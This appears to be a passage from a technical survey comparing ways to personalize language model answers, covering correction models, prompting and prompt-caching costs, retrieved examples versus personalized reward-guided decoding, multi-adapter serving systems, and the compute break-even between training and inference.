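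*Aligner* (2024) trains a correction model on questions, each paired with an original answer and a corrected one. The model learns the difference between the two answers. According to the paper, this is easier than learning to answer from scratch, so a small model is enough. After one training run, developers can use the correction model with any policy. They still need a dataset of corrected answers, and the model moves answers toward whatever qualities those corrections had. The doctor and the father would each need a separate dataset and training run.

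*MetaAligner* (2024) removes the need for separate runs by including the objectives in the correction model's input. Its training data pairs a weaker response with one that scores higher on the stated objectives, and the model learns to write the stronger response from the weaker one. The weaker responses come from the dataset, so the policy doesn't have to generate anything during training. The computation needed for training therefore depends on the size of the correction model and the data, not on the size of the policy. By weight count, training a 7-billion-weight correction model takes about a tenth of the computation per token of training a 70-billion-weight policy. The data still has to show which response is better on each objective.

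Every user's request then requires a second generation. The policy writes a draft, and the correction model reads it and writes the final version. If the two versions are equally long and both models have 7 billion weights, this takes about three times the computation of the draft alone. If the policy has 70 billion weights and the correction model still has 7 billion, the correction adds only about 20 percent. Either way, the correction model can't start until the draft is complete.

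*Stream Aligner* (2025) shortens this wait by correcting one sentence at a time. Its correction model copies sentences that are already good and rewrites the others. The policy continues from the corrected text, so an early correction can improve the rest of the answer. However, the two models must take turns throughout the response, and the policy has to process each rewritten sentence before it continues.

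Chen and colleagues compared both kinds of correction model with PAD on helpfulness, harmlessness and humor together. In GPT-4's comparisons with the unchanged policy, MetaAligner won 71 percent of the time on the Personalized Soups prompts and 72 percent on the HelpSteer2 prompts, while PAD won 78 and 69 percent. The reward models rated PAD much higher overall, though the two that measured helpfulness ranked different methods first. Aligner won only 51 percent on each set because it won just 12 and 8 percent on humor. It doesn't take the user's objectives as input, so it couldn't be instructed to make responses funnier.

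MetaAligner can handle a new objective without more training if a description in its input is enough. Otherwise, developers would need to train it again on new pairs of weaker and stronger responses. PAD had a higher win rate than MetaAligner on all eight combinations of traits that Chen and colleagues tested, but PAD's guide had already trained on ratings similar to some of those traits.

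## Prompts and examples compared with reward-guided methods

The simplest way to personalize a response is to put the user's wishes in the prompt. The doctor can ask for three sentences at the level of a journal abstract, and an unchanged policy can write them with one forward pass per token. If the doctor finds it hard to describe a good answer, the system can show the model earlier answers that the doctor liked. Neither approach requires training or a guide model, so a reward-guided method has to produce clearly better text to justify the extra computation.

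### What a longer prompt costs

Suppose the doctor's profile takes 1,000 tokens and each answer takes 500. Estimated from the number of weights, a model does as much arithmetic to read a token as to write one, so adding the profile triples the computation for the answer. A guide model as large as the policy would only double it. But the model reads the whole profile in parallel and writes the answer one token at a time, so reading takes much less time per token, and providers charge less for it. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists output tokens at five times the price of input tokens for every model. At Claude Opus 5's prices, the answer costs 1.25 cents and the profile adds 0.5 cents, or 40 percent.

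Prefix caching can remove most of this charge. While a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token, known as key-value states, and refers back to them as it writes. The provider can store these states and reuse them for later requests that begin with exactly the same text. For Opus 5, the costs are:

| Handling of the 1,000-token profile | Cost of the profile | Added to the cost of a 500-token answer |
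|---|---|---|
| No caching | 0.5 cents | 40% |
| First request, which stores the profile | 0.625 cents | 50% |
| Later requests, which reuse it | 0.05 cents | 4% |

The discount is larger on some newer models. Reading from the cache costs 5 percent of the ordinary input price on Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic, and 2.5 percent on Claude Fable 5.1. At the Fable 5.1 rate, the stored profile would add 1 percent to the cost of an answer.

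The developer's savings depend on how soon the doctor asks another question. For ten questions in a row, the system stores the profile once and reuses it nine times. This costs 2.15 times the ordinary price of reading the profile once, compared with ten times that price without storage. The figure is the same for most OpenAI models since GPT-5.6. At Opus 5 prices, the stored profile adds 8.6 percent to the cost of the ten answers. But Anthropic's cache normally lasts five minutes after each use, and OpenAI's lasts at least 30 minutes. Both companies charge more to store text for longer. If the doctor asks one question a day, storing the profile for five minutes costs 25 percent more than reading it normally.

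The order of the prompt also matters, because changing one word prevents the reuse of everything after it. Instructions for all users should come first, followed by the profile and then the question. If the profile came first, users couldn't share the cached instructions. This order also helps the prefix reach the minimum length for caching, which is 1,024 tokens for OpenAI's models since GPT-5.6. The profile alone is slightly too short, but the shared instructions before it count toward the minimum.

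### How ChatGPT personalizes its answers

OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) recommends two features for adapting ChatGPT to a user's preferences. In custom instructions, users write what ChatGPT should know about them and how it should respond. Memory carries information over from earlier chats. Changes to the instructions take effect in future conversations, so a user can edit them to switch from full pages to short answers.

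OpenAI also offers six personalities besides the default: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes further settings for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji. The doctor might choose Efficient, while the father might choose Friendly and ask for complete explanations in his custom instructions. OpenAI's developer guide, *Shaping your agent's personality*, explains that developers can steer a model in a similar way by describing a personality in its instructions. This suggests that a preset doesn't need its own policy, although OpenAI may also train its models to follow these descriptions well.

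ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved notes, custom instructions, files and connected apps, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT searches for relevant context only when this is likely to improve a response. *Dreaming* explains how OpenAI builds this memory. The 2024 version saved notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember something. Since April 2025, a background process has also drawn on users' past chats, and OpenAI introduced a more capable version in 2026. Users don't have to wait for this process, but it moves part of the computation for personalization from the response to repeated processing of old conversations.

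### Retrieving examples

Retrieval uses examples of the user's preferences instead of a description. The system stores the user's earlier prompts with the responses the user preferred. When a new question arrives, a small model turns it into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the system finds the stored prompts with the most similar embeddings. It copies those prompts and their preferred responses into the new prompt, and the policy imitates them. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the policy's weights.

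Examples take more space than a description. Eight examples of 300 tokens each add 2,400 tokens to the prompt. At Opus 5 prices, reading them costs 1.2 cents, almost as much as writing a 500-token answer. A system that always uses the same eight examples can cache them and pay about 0.12 cents per read while the cache lasts. A system that retrieves different examples for each question usually pays the full price because the prefix changes.

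### Accurate rewards and accurate guidance

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether personalized reward models work better than examples. They argue that developers can't afford to fine-tune a policy with reinforcement learning for every user and that best-of-N sampling is too slow, so they used the rewards to guide decoding with ARGS. They tested three datasets:

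| Dataset | Training users and comparisons per user | New users and comparisons per user | Size of reward model | Sizes of policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (Reddit summaries) | 10 users, 2,097 each | 31 users, 100 each | 135 million weights | 135 million to 1.7 billion |
| PRISM | 1,232 users, 22 each | 139 users, 15 each | 0.5 billion | 0.5 to 7 billion |
| Pref-LaMP (titles of research papers) | 485 users, 49 each | 126 users, 49 each | 0.5 billion | 0.5 to 7 billion |

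Researchers usually measure a personalized reward model's accuracy, which is how often it gives the user's preferred response a higher score than the rejected one. Rezk and colleagues add policy accuracy, which tests the score used during decoding. For a whole response, this score is

$$s_u(x,y) = \sum_t \big[\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_u(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of guidance. Policy accuracy is the share of comparisons in which $s_u$ is higher for the response that the user preferred.

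A good reward model can fail as a guide if the policy outweighs it. Suppose the doctor preferred answer A to answer B, and the reward model correctly gives A more points in total, 3 to B's 1. If the log-probabilities under the policy are −60 for A and −55 for B, guidance with $\lambda = 1$ gives −57 for A and −54 for B, so B still ranks higher. With $\lambda = 3$, the scores are −51 and −52, and A ranks higher.

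On TLDR, the two measures often disagreed:

| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy, 1.7-billion-weight policy |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | 87.0% | can't guide decoding |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| MPU-Avg, with a small network for each user | 77.8% | 52.9% |
| One reward model for everyone | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| GenARM | 53.7% | 62.6% |
| Policy without guidance | n/a | 64.6% |

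Rezk and colleagues summarize the relationship with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of method pairs that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. On TLDR, $\tau$ was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on policy size. If there are no ties, this means the better reward model was also the better guide in only 54 to 66 percent of pairs.

LoRe was the only guided method that did better than the unguided policy. Its policy accuracy was about 81 percent at all three sizes, compared with 62 to 65 percent for the unguided policy. Personalized rewards can evidently be useful when users differ in a simple way and each new user supplies 100 comparisons.

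However, LoRe's policy accuracy barely changed with the size of the policy and stayed close to its reward-model accuracy. The reward probably dominated the combined score, since the researchers chose $\lambda$ to maximize policy accuracy on the training users. If so, the 81 percent mostly measures the reward model again. The researchers didn't test whether the Reddit summaries written under LoRe's guidance suited the users better.

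The comparison with the unguided policy is also slightly uneven, because the paper defines the unguided policy's log-probability as an average over tokens and the guided score as a sum. A sum tends to favor shorter responses, so part of the difference may come from response length.

### PRISM favors the shared reward model

On PRISM, a single reward model shared by all users was 77.9 percent accurate, higher than any personalized model. PReF came second with 74.3 percent, and LoRe had 66.0 percent. These figures come from only one test comparison per new user, so the standard error is about four points. On the full test set, the shared model scored 64.5 percent, close to the result of Cai and colleagues, and PReF scored 62.7 percent.

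The order changed for policy accuracy. VPL scored 66.4 percent against the shared model's 64.5 percent with the 0.5-billion-weight policy, and 65.7 against 64.5 percent with the 1.5-billion-weight policy, but it fell slightly behind with the two larger policies. With 139 test comparisons, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The PRISM results give no good evidence that personalized rewards guide a policy better than a shared reward does.

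Rezk and colleagues also explain why earlier results looked better. The PReF researchers replaced PRISM's human choices with choices simulated by GPT-4o-mini, because their method needs many users to judge the same responses. Their version has 50 simulated users for every pair of responses and more than three times as many comparisons as Rezk and colleagues extracted from the real data. LoRe's published code doesn't reproduce its PRISM results because of errors in preparing the dataset.

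### Comparing generated titles with users' own

Neither kind of accuracy measures what a model writes. Pref-LaMP, which Rezk and colleagues built from an existing dataset, allows this measurement because it contains text the users wrote themselves. The model writes a title for a paper from its abstract, and the program compares this title with the author's own. In the preference data, the author's title is the preferred response, and the title of a different paper on a similar subject is the rejected one.

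The main measure is ROUGE-1, which counts the words that two texts share and runs from 0 to 100. The example prompts contained eight of the author's earlier comparisons, either chosen at random or retrieved for their similarity to the new abstract:

| Weights in the policy | No personalization | Best reward-guided method | Random examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.3 | 41.4 | 38.2 | 40.0 |
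| 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 45.5 | 43.1 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 44.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 45.5 | 46.0 | 47.4 | 48.9 |

Examples did worse than no personalization with the smallest policy, but with the largest, retrieved examples beat the best reward-guided method by 2.9 points, or roughly one more matching word in every three or four ten-word titles. Random examples kept about half of the gain, so a developer who caches a fixed set would probably keep that half and pay much less for input. Scores rose further with more than eight retrieved examples, with no sign of a limit for the larger policies.

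More accurate rankings didn't lead to better titles. With the 3-billion-weight policy, a version of the shared reward model that averages its scores over tokens had the highest policy accuracy, 78.0 percent. But its titles scored only 36.4, more than eight points below the unguided policy's. Across all methods, both kinds of accuracy had a weak negative correlation with ROUGE-1.

Guidance may have had little effect in many of these tests. LoRe, MPU-Avg and the ordinary shared reward model ranked responses with very different accuracy, but the titles they produced scored within 0.05 points of one another at every policy size. Their small gains over the unguided policy probably came from something they had in common, such as the way ARGS picks tokens, rather than from what each reward model had learned about the authors.

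Using examples did not take less computation per response than reward guidance. If eight examples take 2,400 tokens, the policy has to process all of them before writing a title of perhaps 15 tokens. Suppose ARGS scores ten candidates per token with a reward model that has a fourteenth as many weights as the policy. By weight count, scoring the title takes about as much computation as running the policy on 11 tokens, and processing the abstract with the reward model adds the equivalent of about 20 more. Using examples avoids training a reward model but requires the policy to process a longer input for each response.

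### When the guide also grades the text

Many studies of guided decoding score the responses with the same reward model that guided them. This is circular, because guidance selects text that the reward model overrates as well as text that it rates correctly.

The effect can be large even when the scorer is meaningless. Suppose a scorer assigns every text a fixed random number, and a method writes ten responses and returns the one with the highest number. By the formula for best-of-N, the same scorer will rate that response above a new one 10/11 of the time, or 91 percent, although users would prefer it only half the time.

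Rezk and colleagues used each reward model to compare the titles it had guided with unguided ones on Pref-LaMP. With the 7-billion-weight policy, GenARM's reward model scored its guided titles higher 99.8 percent of the time, although their ROUGE-1 score was slightly lower than that of the unguided titles (45.2 compared with 45.5). The ordinary shared reward model scored its guided titles higher 99.9 percent of the time, and their ROUGE-1 score was half a point higher. LoRe's reward model scored its guided titles higher only 73.7 percent of the time, although they had the same ROUGE-1 score as the shared model's titles.

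These comparisons are especially unfair to prompting, because a prompt doesn't push the text toward a particular reward model's errors. Measuring a reward model's accuracy on existing responses avoids the problem, since the model didn't influence how they were written. So does comparing generated text with the user's own. A separate AI judge helps, but Rezk and colleagues point out that it is still only a stand-in for the user and can't show whether even the best method is good enough.

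### How far the result extends

Rezk and colleagues recommend retrieved examples over personalized reward models for policies with at least 3 billion weights. Their evidence comes from one writing task, in which the abstract largely determines a good title and leaves little room for personal taste. The rejected titles belong to other papers, so a reward model can often identify the right one by subject alone, which probably explains why a shared reward model reached 85 percent accuracy. What people write also differs from what they like to read, so the doctor's own papers wouldn't reveal a wish for three-sentence answers.

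Word overlap is a narrow measure of quality, because a title can suit an author and still share few words with the original. Retrieved examples also came first with the two larger policies on BERTScore, which compares meaning instead of exact words, so the result doesn't depend on ROUGE alone. But a title can score higher on either measure by getting the subject right as well as by matching the author's style. Earlier titles on a similar subject may supply useful technical words, and any author's titles would show the usual format. A test with examples from other authors would have shown how much of the gain came from using the author's own titles.

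The study may also underestimate reward models. Its guides had at most 0.5 billion weights, and the version of LoRe intended for harder datasets ran without the large pretrained reward model that its designers had used. Newer personalized reward models, such as P-GenRM by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, are designed to handle more varied preferences and users with little feedback. But P-GenRM writes out its evaluations, so using it to guide every token would be extremely slow.

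The paper also lacks a full comparison with policy training. It reports identical results at every policy size for P-DPO, which trains a policy on each user's comparisons, so the team evidently tested it at only one size. In the table for the smallest policy, P-DPO scored 40.7, slightly above retrieved examples and below the best guided method.

Other studies agree only in part. When GPT models judged the responses, PAD and CLIPer had small advantages over prompting, while Persona-judge, which itself consists of prompts, reported large ones. In Pref-LaMP, larger policies made better use of examples. The largest one tested is far smaller than the models behind today's assistants, so this trend is probably more informative about those assistants than any single score.

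### Where prompts fall short

Some users can't say what they want or don't think to say it. Guan and colleagues distinguish explicit preferences, which users state, from implicit ones, which a system has to infer from what users write and do. Their example is a business consultant who complains that an explanation of quantum computing is too theoretical and later chooses practical travel tips over cultural history. When the consultant asks about blockchain, the system should offer an everyday comparison even though the consultant didn't ask for one.

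Examples can convey such a preference without anyone naming it. A language model can also infer the preference and describe it in the prompt, but SynthesizeMe's results suggest that this helps little when the user has made only a few choices.

Preferences may conflict. OpenAI warns that a saved memory of a user's preference for serious, professional responses may override or weaken the personality they have selected. A developer can set the balance between two such traits with a weighted reward, while a prompt leaves it mostly to the model. Guan and colleagues note that someone who usually wants short answers may want a long one if it is highly professional. A weighted sum with constant weights can't express this exception, but a user can state it in a prompt.

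Long histories create different problems. Guan and colleagues point out that people reveal their preferences only occasionally, so the relevant remarks are hard to find in a long history. Xie and colleagues note that a fixed profile adapts poorly when a person's needs change quickly. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for takeout and gets restaurants in Singapore because the stored memory of a trip there, now over, is out of date.

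According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, OpenAI's own tests show that ChatGPT followed users' preferences 71.3 percent of the time with the 2026 memory system, up from 55.3 percent in 2025. Accuracy over long periods rose from 52.2 to 75.1 percent. These are large gains, but the system still failed more than a quarter of the preference tests. In those cases, the system may not have found the preference, or the model may have had the preference in its prompt and not followed it.

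If the preference is in the prompt but the model follows it too weakly, developers can amplify it during decoding. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (2025) does this in much the same way as Amulet. It requires a second pass for each token, which about doubled the generation time for the Vicuna model, and too much amplification could make the responses worse. Amplification can't help when the memory system left the preference out of the prompt.

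## Serving many users and the break-even between training and inference

Stating a preference in a prompt adds a few kilobytes of text to each request, and all users can share one policy. Training a policy or an adapter for each user removes that text, but the provider must store the trained weights and load them whenever that user sends a request. Training takes less computation overall only if those weights produce enough answers.

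### Storage per user

A model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *InfiniLoRA*, put an adapter for Llama 3 8B at 0.21 gigabytes with a rank of 64. The rank is the width of the adapter's thin matrices, and the adapter's size is proportional to it. A 1,000-token profile takes about 4 kilobytes, and the personalized reward model of Cai and colleagues needs only two weights per user:

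| Stored for each user | 1,000 users | 1 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Full 8-billion-weight model | 16 terabytes | 16,000 terabytes |
| Adapter, rank 64 | 210 gigabytes | 210 terabytes |
| Adapter, rank 8 | 26 gigabytes | 26 terabytes |
| Profile of 1,000 tokens | 4 megabytes | 4 gigabytes |
| Two reward weights | 8 kilobytes | 8 megabytes |

A million rank-64 adapters would fit on about a dozen large hard disks, so disk space is a minor constraint. Graphics processor memory is much scarcer. A processor with 80 gigabytes has 64 left after loading the base model, enough for about 300 of these adapters if it stored nothing else.

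Adapters can be much larger on mixture-of-experts models, which divide some layers into many blocks and run only a few of them for each token. An adapter for such a model may need separate matrices for every block. For Qwen3 30B A3B, which has 128 blocks per layer, Chen, Ruan and colleagues calculate 6.18 gigabytes per adapter, about a tenth of the size of the model, so only 16 adapters fit in 100 gigabytes.

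### Many adapters on one base model

An adapter changes a weight matrix $W$ by adding the product of two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 16, $W$ contains 16.8 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ together contain 131,000, or 0.8 percent as many. A server can apply the adapter to an input $x$ in two ways:

$$x(W + AB) = xW + xAB$$

The left side merges the adapter into the model, which adds no work per token but produces a separate model for each user. The right side keeps $W$ unchanged and adds a small correction, so all users can share the large multiplication $xW$.

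When users share a model, the GPU can read its weights once per generation step for many conversations. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) measured the benefit on an A100 GPU. Going from one short conversation to 32 raised the time per step only from 11 to 13 milliseconds, so the GPU generated about 27 times as many tokens per second. With longer conversations, the time rose from 17 to 34 milliseconds, which still gave 16 times as many tokens per second. Using a separate merged model for each user would lose this advantage.

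Punica computes $xW$ for a whole batch, then uses a custom GPU program to add each request's correction. When a request needs an adapter that isn't on the GPU, Punica copies it from main memory. The copy takes about 2 milliseconds and overlaps with a generation step of about 30 milliseconds. With a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, Punica generated about 1,044 tokens per second whether the requests shared one adapter or each used a different one. Overall, it had 12 times the throughput of the serving systems then available, which could batch requests only if they used the same adapter.

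Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) concentrated on memory in *S-LoRA*. Their system keeps all adapters in the computer's main memory and copies only those needed for the current batch to the graphics processor. There, the adapters share one pool of memory with each conversation's key-value cache. The system divides this pool into small pages, so adapters and caches of different sizes leave few unusable gaps. It also loads the adapters for waiting requests in advance.

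On one A100, S-LoRA handled 8.05 requests per second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000, a loss of about 5 percent. Throughput stopped falling at around 100 adapters because each batch can include only a limited number of users, no matter how many adapters are stored in main memory. A server running separate merged models handled 2.04 requests per second with five adapters and ran out of memory with 100. These adapters had a rank of only 8. With a mixture of ranks up to 64, S-LoRA's throughput fell by 10 percent between five adapters and 2,000.

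Later systems deal with conditions that these tests didn't cover. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) assigns adapters to servers according to their rank and popularity. In tests with 50 to 200 adapters, this method served up to twice as many requests as S-LoRA. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) describes Chameleon, which keeps popular adapters in idle GPU memory, and JointSerLoRA, which accounts for competition between adapters and key-value caches for space.

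Chen, Ruan and colleagues served 256 adapters of 1.69 gigabytes each on eight processors. When only a small share of the adapters fit in GPU memory, the slowest 5 percent of requests waited hundreds of seconds for the first token, against a target of a quarter of a second. InfiniLoRA moves the adapters to a separate server, which computes their corrections while the main processors run the base model. This let the system handle about three times as many requests within its time limits.

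Even adapters that fit in memory can slow a server down. *LoRazor* (2026) reports that the throughput of vLLM, a widely used serving program, falls as users request a larger number of different adapters. With 128 adapters, skipping some of the adapter computation raised throughput to 2.5–3 times vLLM's, though part of the gain came from slightly shorter responses. Skipping an adapter could also weaken the personalization it provides.

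Adapters also interfere with prompt caching. An ordinary adapter changes the key-value states that the model computes for the shared instructions, so the doctor and the father can no longer share a stored copy. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) addresses this with adapters that take effect only partway through the text. The states before that point match the base model's, so the server can reuse them.

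Instead of training an adapter for each of a million users, a provider can train one hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. It takes a description of the user or some of the user's examples and produces an adapter in one pass. PARM does this on a small scale when it adjusts its guide to the user's preference weights. The provider can delete a user's adapter and generate it again later. But training the hypernetwork requires data from many users, and its adapters may fit users with unusual tastes poorly. A generated adapter also uses as much GPU memory as a trained one while the user is active.

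### How a guide slows a busy server

Guided decoding needs no adapter for each user, and a guide that takes preference weights as input can serve users with different preferences in the same batch. By operation count, a guide as large as the policy should halve throughput. On a busy server, throughput can fall further because the guide needs memory for its own weights and key-value cache.

Suppose a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory serves an 8-billion-weight policy, and each conversation is 1,500 tokens long. Chen, Ruan and colleagues put the cache at 0.16 gigabytes per 1,024 tokens, which comes to 0.23 gigabytes per conversation. The policy leaves 64 gigabytes free, enough for 273 conversations. Adding a guide of the same size reduces the free space to 48 gigabytes and doubles the cache for each conversation, so only 102 fit.

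If memory is full in both cases, the processor reads about 80 gigabytes at each step and takes about the same time. Throughput is then roughly proportional to the number of conversations:

| What runs on the processor | Conversations that fit | Throughput, relative to the policy alone | Throughput predicted by operation count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 273 | 100% | 100% |
| Policy and a guide a tenth of its size | 242 | 89% | 91% |
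| Policy and a different rank-16 adapter for each user | 223 | 82% | over 99% |
| Policy and a different rank-64 adapter for each user | 144 | 53% | 99% |
| Policy and a guide of the same size | 102 | 38% | 50% |

The row for the smaller guide assumes that its cache is also a tenth of the size. Methods that run one model with two prompts need a second cache but not a second set of weights, so they would fit about 137 conversations. This is half the original number, which agrees with the operation count.

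The loss in throughput is greater with less memory. A 40-gigabyte processor could hold 102 conversations with the policy alone but only 17 with the large guide, so throughput would fall to a sixth. The operation count is about right when there is plenty of memory and few users. For 32 conversations, the 80-gigabyte processor would read 23.5 gigabytes per step without the guide and 47 with it, so guidance would double the time per step.

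These estimates are calculations based on published memory sizes, and a real server would also lose time coordinating the two models. They suggest that per-user adapters are less efficient than expected from their operation counts. Rank-64 adapters would reduce a full server's throughput by almost half if every user in the batch had a different adapter.

### When training pays for itself

Training takes a fixed amount of compute, while guidance adds compute to every token. To find where the totals are equal, we can use the common estimate that a forward pass takes 2 operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. A training update takes about 6, because the backward pass that computes the adjustments takes twice as many operations as the forward pass.

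RLHF with PPO uses four models, which we assume are the same size. The policy generates a response, which takes 2 operations per weight per token. The reference policy, reward model and value model each process the response, which adds 6. Updating the policy and the value model once each adds 12, for a total of 20 operations per weight per token.

Let $c$ be this training cost, $D$ the number of tokens in the training responses, and $e$ the extra computation per token of an answer, measured in passes of the policy. Training and the extra computation cost the same after $T$ generated tokens, where

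$$2\,e\,T = c\,D \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = \frac{c\,D}{2\,e}$$

For RLHF and one extra pass, $T$ is $10D$. A policy trained for one preference therefore breaks even after it has generated ten times as many tokens as it was trained on.

Suppose training uses 20,000 responses of 128 tokens, or 2.56 million tokens. The break-even is then about 26 million generated tokens, or 51,200 answers of 500 tokens. One user who asks 20 questions a day would need seven years to reach it. If 10,000 such users share the preference, together they would reach it in about six hours.

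DPO uses only the policy and the reference policy. Updating the policy takes 6 operations per parameter for each token, and running the reference policy on the response takes 2. With this total of 8, DPO breaks even after about four times as many tokens as it was trained on. For the same amount of training text, arranged as 10,000 comparisons, the break-even point is 20,480 answers. One user would take 2.8 years to reach it, and 10,000 users would take about two and a half hours.

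The same formula applies to other ways of spending computation on each answer:

| What training would replace | Extra passes, $e$ | RLHF, one user | DPO, one user | RLHF, 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guide a tenth of the policy's size | 0.1 | 70 years | 28 years | 2.6 days |
| A guide as large as the policy | 1 | 7 years | 2.8 years | 6 hours |
| A 1,000-token profile, processed again for every answer | 2 | 3.5 years | 1.4 years | 3 hours |
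| Best-of-ten with a scorer as large as the policy | 19 | 4.4 months | 54 days | 19 minutes |

The number of users in these calculations is the number who share a preference setting. Suppose 10,000 users are spread evenly over 1,001 weight vectors, which is how many there are for five objectives with weights in steps of 0.1. Each vector then has about ten users, and a separate RLHF policy for each vector would take 256 days to break even instead of six hours. A single policy that takes the weights as input could still break even in six hours if it needed no more training than one of the separate policies.

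The break-even count starts again with each new base model. If the developer changes models every six months, one person receives about 3,650 answers from each. About 14 people would have to share an RLHF policy, or six a DPO policy, for its training to break even before the next change. Users' preferences also change, but Cai and colleagues acknowledge that even their quickly adapted reward model assumes they stay the same.

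### What the break-even leaves out

The calculation assumes that the guide already exists. This is reasonable when comparing guided decoding with RLHF, because both can use the same reward model and labels, but DPO doesn't need a reward model. Training a guide of the same size on the same comparisons takes about 6 operations per weight and token, only 2 fewer than DPO. If the guide would serve just one preference, DPO uses less total compute than guided decoding after 5,120 answers, or about eight and a half months for one user. If the guide serves many weightings, the developer trains it once, while DPO needs a training run for each.

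The cost of labels matters most when RLHF is compared with prompting. For an 8-billion-weight policy, the RLHF run above takes about $4 \times 10^{17}$ operations. An A100 working at a third of its peak speed would finish in a little over an hour, for a few dollars in rent. Ten thousand new human comparisons would cost $6,700 at the lowest price given earlier. A developer who can state the preference in a prompt avoids that expense, which savings in computation are unlikely to recover for a single user.

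Several other factors move the break-even for RLHF:

| Change to the calculation | Break-even, as a multiple of the training tokens |
|---|---|
| One update per response, as above | 10 |
| Four PPO updates per response | 28 |
| Three full runs to get one usable policy | 30 |
| Training adapters instead of all weights | 8 |
| Counting processor time instead of operations | about 4 |

Adapters reduce the compute for each update from about 6 operations to 4, because training doesn't have to calculate adjustments for the frozen weights. For DPO, this lowers the multiple from four to three. The reduction is modest because training still requires forward and backward passes through the base model.

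The last row accounts for the low efficiency of generation. In the Punica measurements, 32 short conversations used only about 11 percent of the A100's peak arithmetic speed. Training on long batches of existing text might reach a third. An operation would then take three times as long during generation as during training, so removing a guide pass saves more time than one would estimate from the operation count. The saving depends on the server, but it could more than halve the time needed to break even on training.

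### Costs by method

In the following table, $M$ is the number of objectives, $N$ is the number of preference settings and $K$ is the number of candidate responses. Each pass counts as one regardless of the model's size, so a small guide uses less compute than its entry suggests.

| Method | Training runs | Models stored | Passes per output token | New weighting of old objectives | New objective |
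|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy per setting (MORLHF) | $M$ reward models, $N$ policies | $N$ policies | 1 | One policy run | Labels, a reward model and a run for each new setting |
| Merged experts (Rewarded Soups) | $M$ reward models, $M$ experts | $M$ experts and the merged models in use | 1 | One merge | Labels, a reward model and an expert |
| One policy that reads the weights (MAESTRO) | $M$ reward models, one policy | One policy | 1 | Nothing | Labels, a reward model and retraining |
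| One adapter per user | One adapter per user | One policy, one adapter per user | 1, plus the adapter | New judgments and another run for that user | The same |
| One guide per objective (GenARM) | $M$ guides | One policy, $M$ guides | $1 + M$ | Nothing | Labels and a guide |
| One shared guide (PARM) | One guide | One policy, one guide | 2 | Nothing | Labels and retraining of the guide |
| Combined experts (MOD) | $M$ experts | $M$ experts | $M$ | Nothing | Labels and an expert |
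| Contrasting prompts (MCA) | $M$ reward models, used to write the prompts | One policy | $2M$ | Nothing | Labels, a reward model and two prompts |
| Best-of-N sampling | $M$ reward models | One policy, $M$ reward models | $K$, plus scoring | Nothing | Labels and a reward model |
| Correction model (MetaAligner) | One correction model | One policy, one correction model | 2, plus reading the draft | A new instruction | A description, or labels and retraining |
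| Preference prompting | None | One policy | 1, plus a longer input | A new sentence | A new sentence |

Only the policies trained per setting and the adapters trained per user need another training run to change the balance between existing objectives. Adding a new objective requires labels in almost every row, including several that need no policy training. The last column therefore matters more than the number of passes for developers who expect to add objectives often.

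### Is the cost objection overstated?

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) considers the objection that personalization is impractical at scale. Critics argue that separate models, stored histories and personalized inference for billions of users would take orders of magnitude more resources, which could make AI assistance too expensive for many people. Gârbacea replies that the concern is "valid but overstated", citing adapters, S-LoRA and Punica. Memory bandwidth and new users with no history remain difficult, but Gârbacea considers these engineering problems rather than fundamental barriers.

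The arithmetic supports this reply for training. Suppose each user supplies 50 comparisons, each between two 128-token responses, and the developer trains an adapter for an 8-billion-weight model with one pass of DPO. At a third of an A100's peak speed, training one adapter takes about six seconds. Training adapters for a million users would take about 71 days on one processor, or less than a day on 100. If the alternative is an existing guide as large as the policy, the guide's extra compute would match that of training the adapter after 77 answers, or four days at 20 answers a day. The seven-year figure came from training on 20,000 responses for one person.

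The evidence on serving is less complete. S-LoRA and Punica showed that thousands of adapters can share a base model, but did not show this for millions. Their design could extend further, since only active users' adapters need space on the processor. A solid-state disk that reads 3 gigabytes per second would load a rank-64 adapter in 0.07 seconds, a delay few users would notice. The more serious problem is that each user in a batch would have a different adapter. A low rank limits the resulting overhead, which supports Gârbacea's position, but the large adapters for mixture-of-experts models increase it.

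Training on fifty comparisons may take only six seconds, but fifty may be too few to learn a person's taste. Gârbacea argues that developers can reduce the need for data by using a few examples, meta-learning, existing opinion surveys and carefully chosen questions. When Cai and colleagues tested meta-learning on PRISM, it barely beat a shared reward model. But its accuracy rose steadily as new users supplied more examples, so better ways of collecting feedback could help.

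Gârbacea also cites gains of 15 to 30 percent for personalized models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized writing and classification tasks, where even a few examples improved results. But a developer can put a few examples in a prompt as easily as in a training set, so these gains are a reason to personalize a model but not necessarily to train one.

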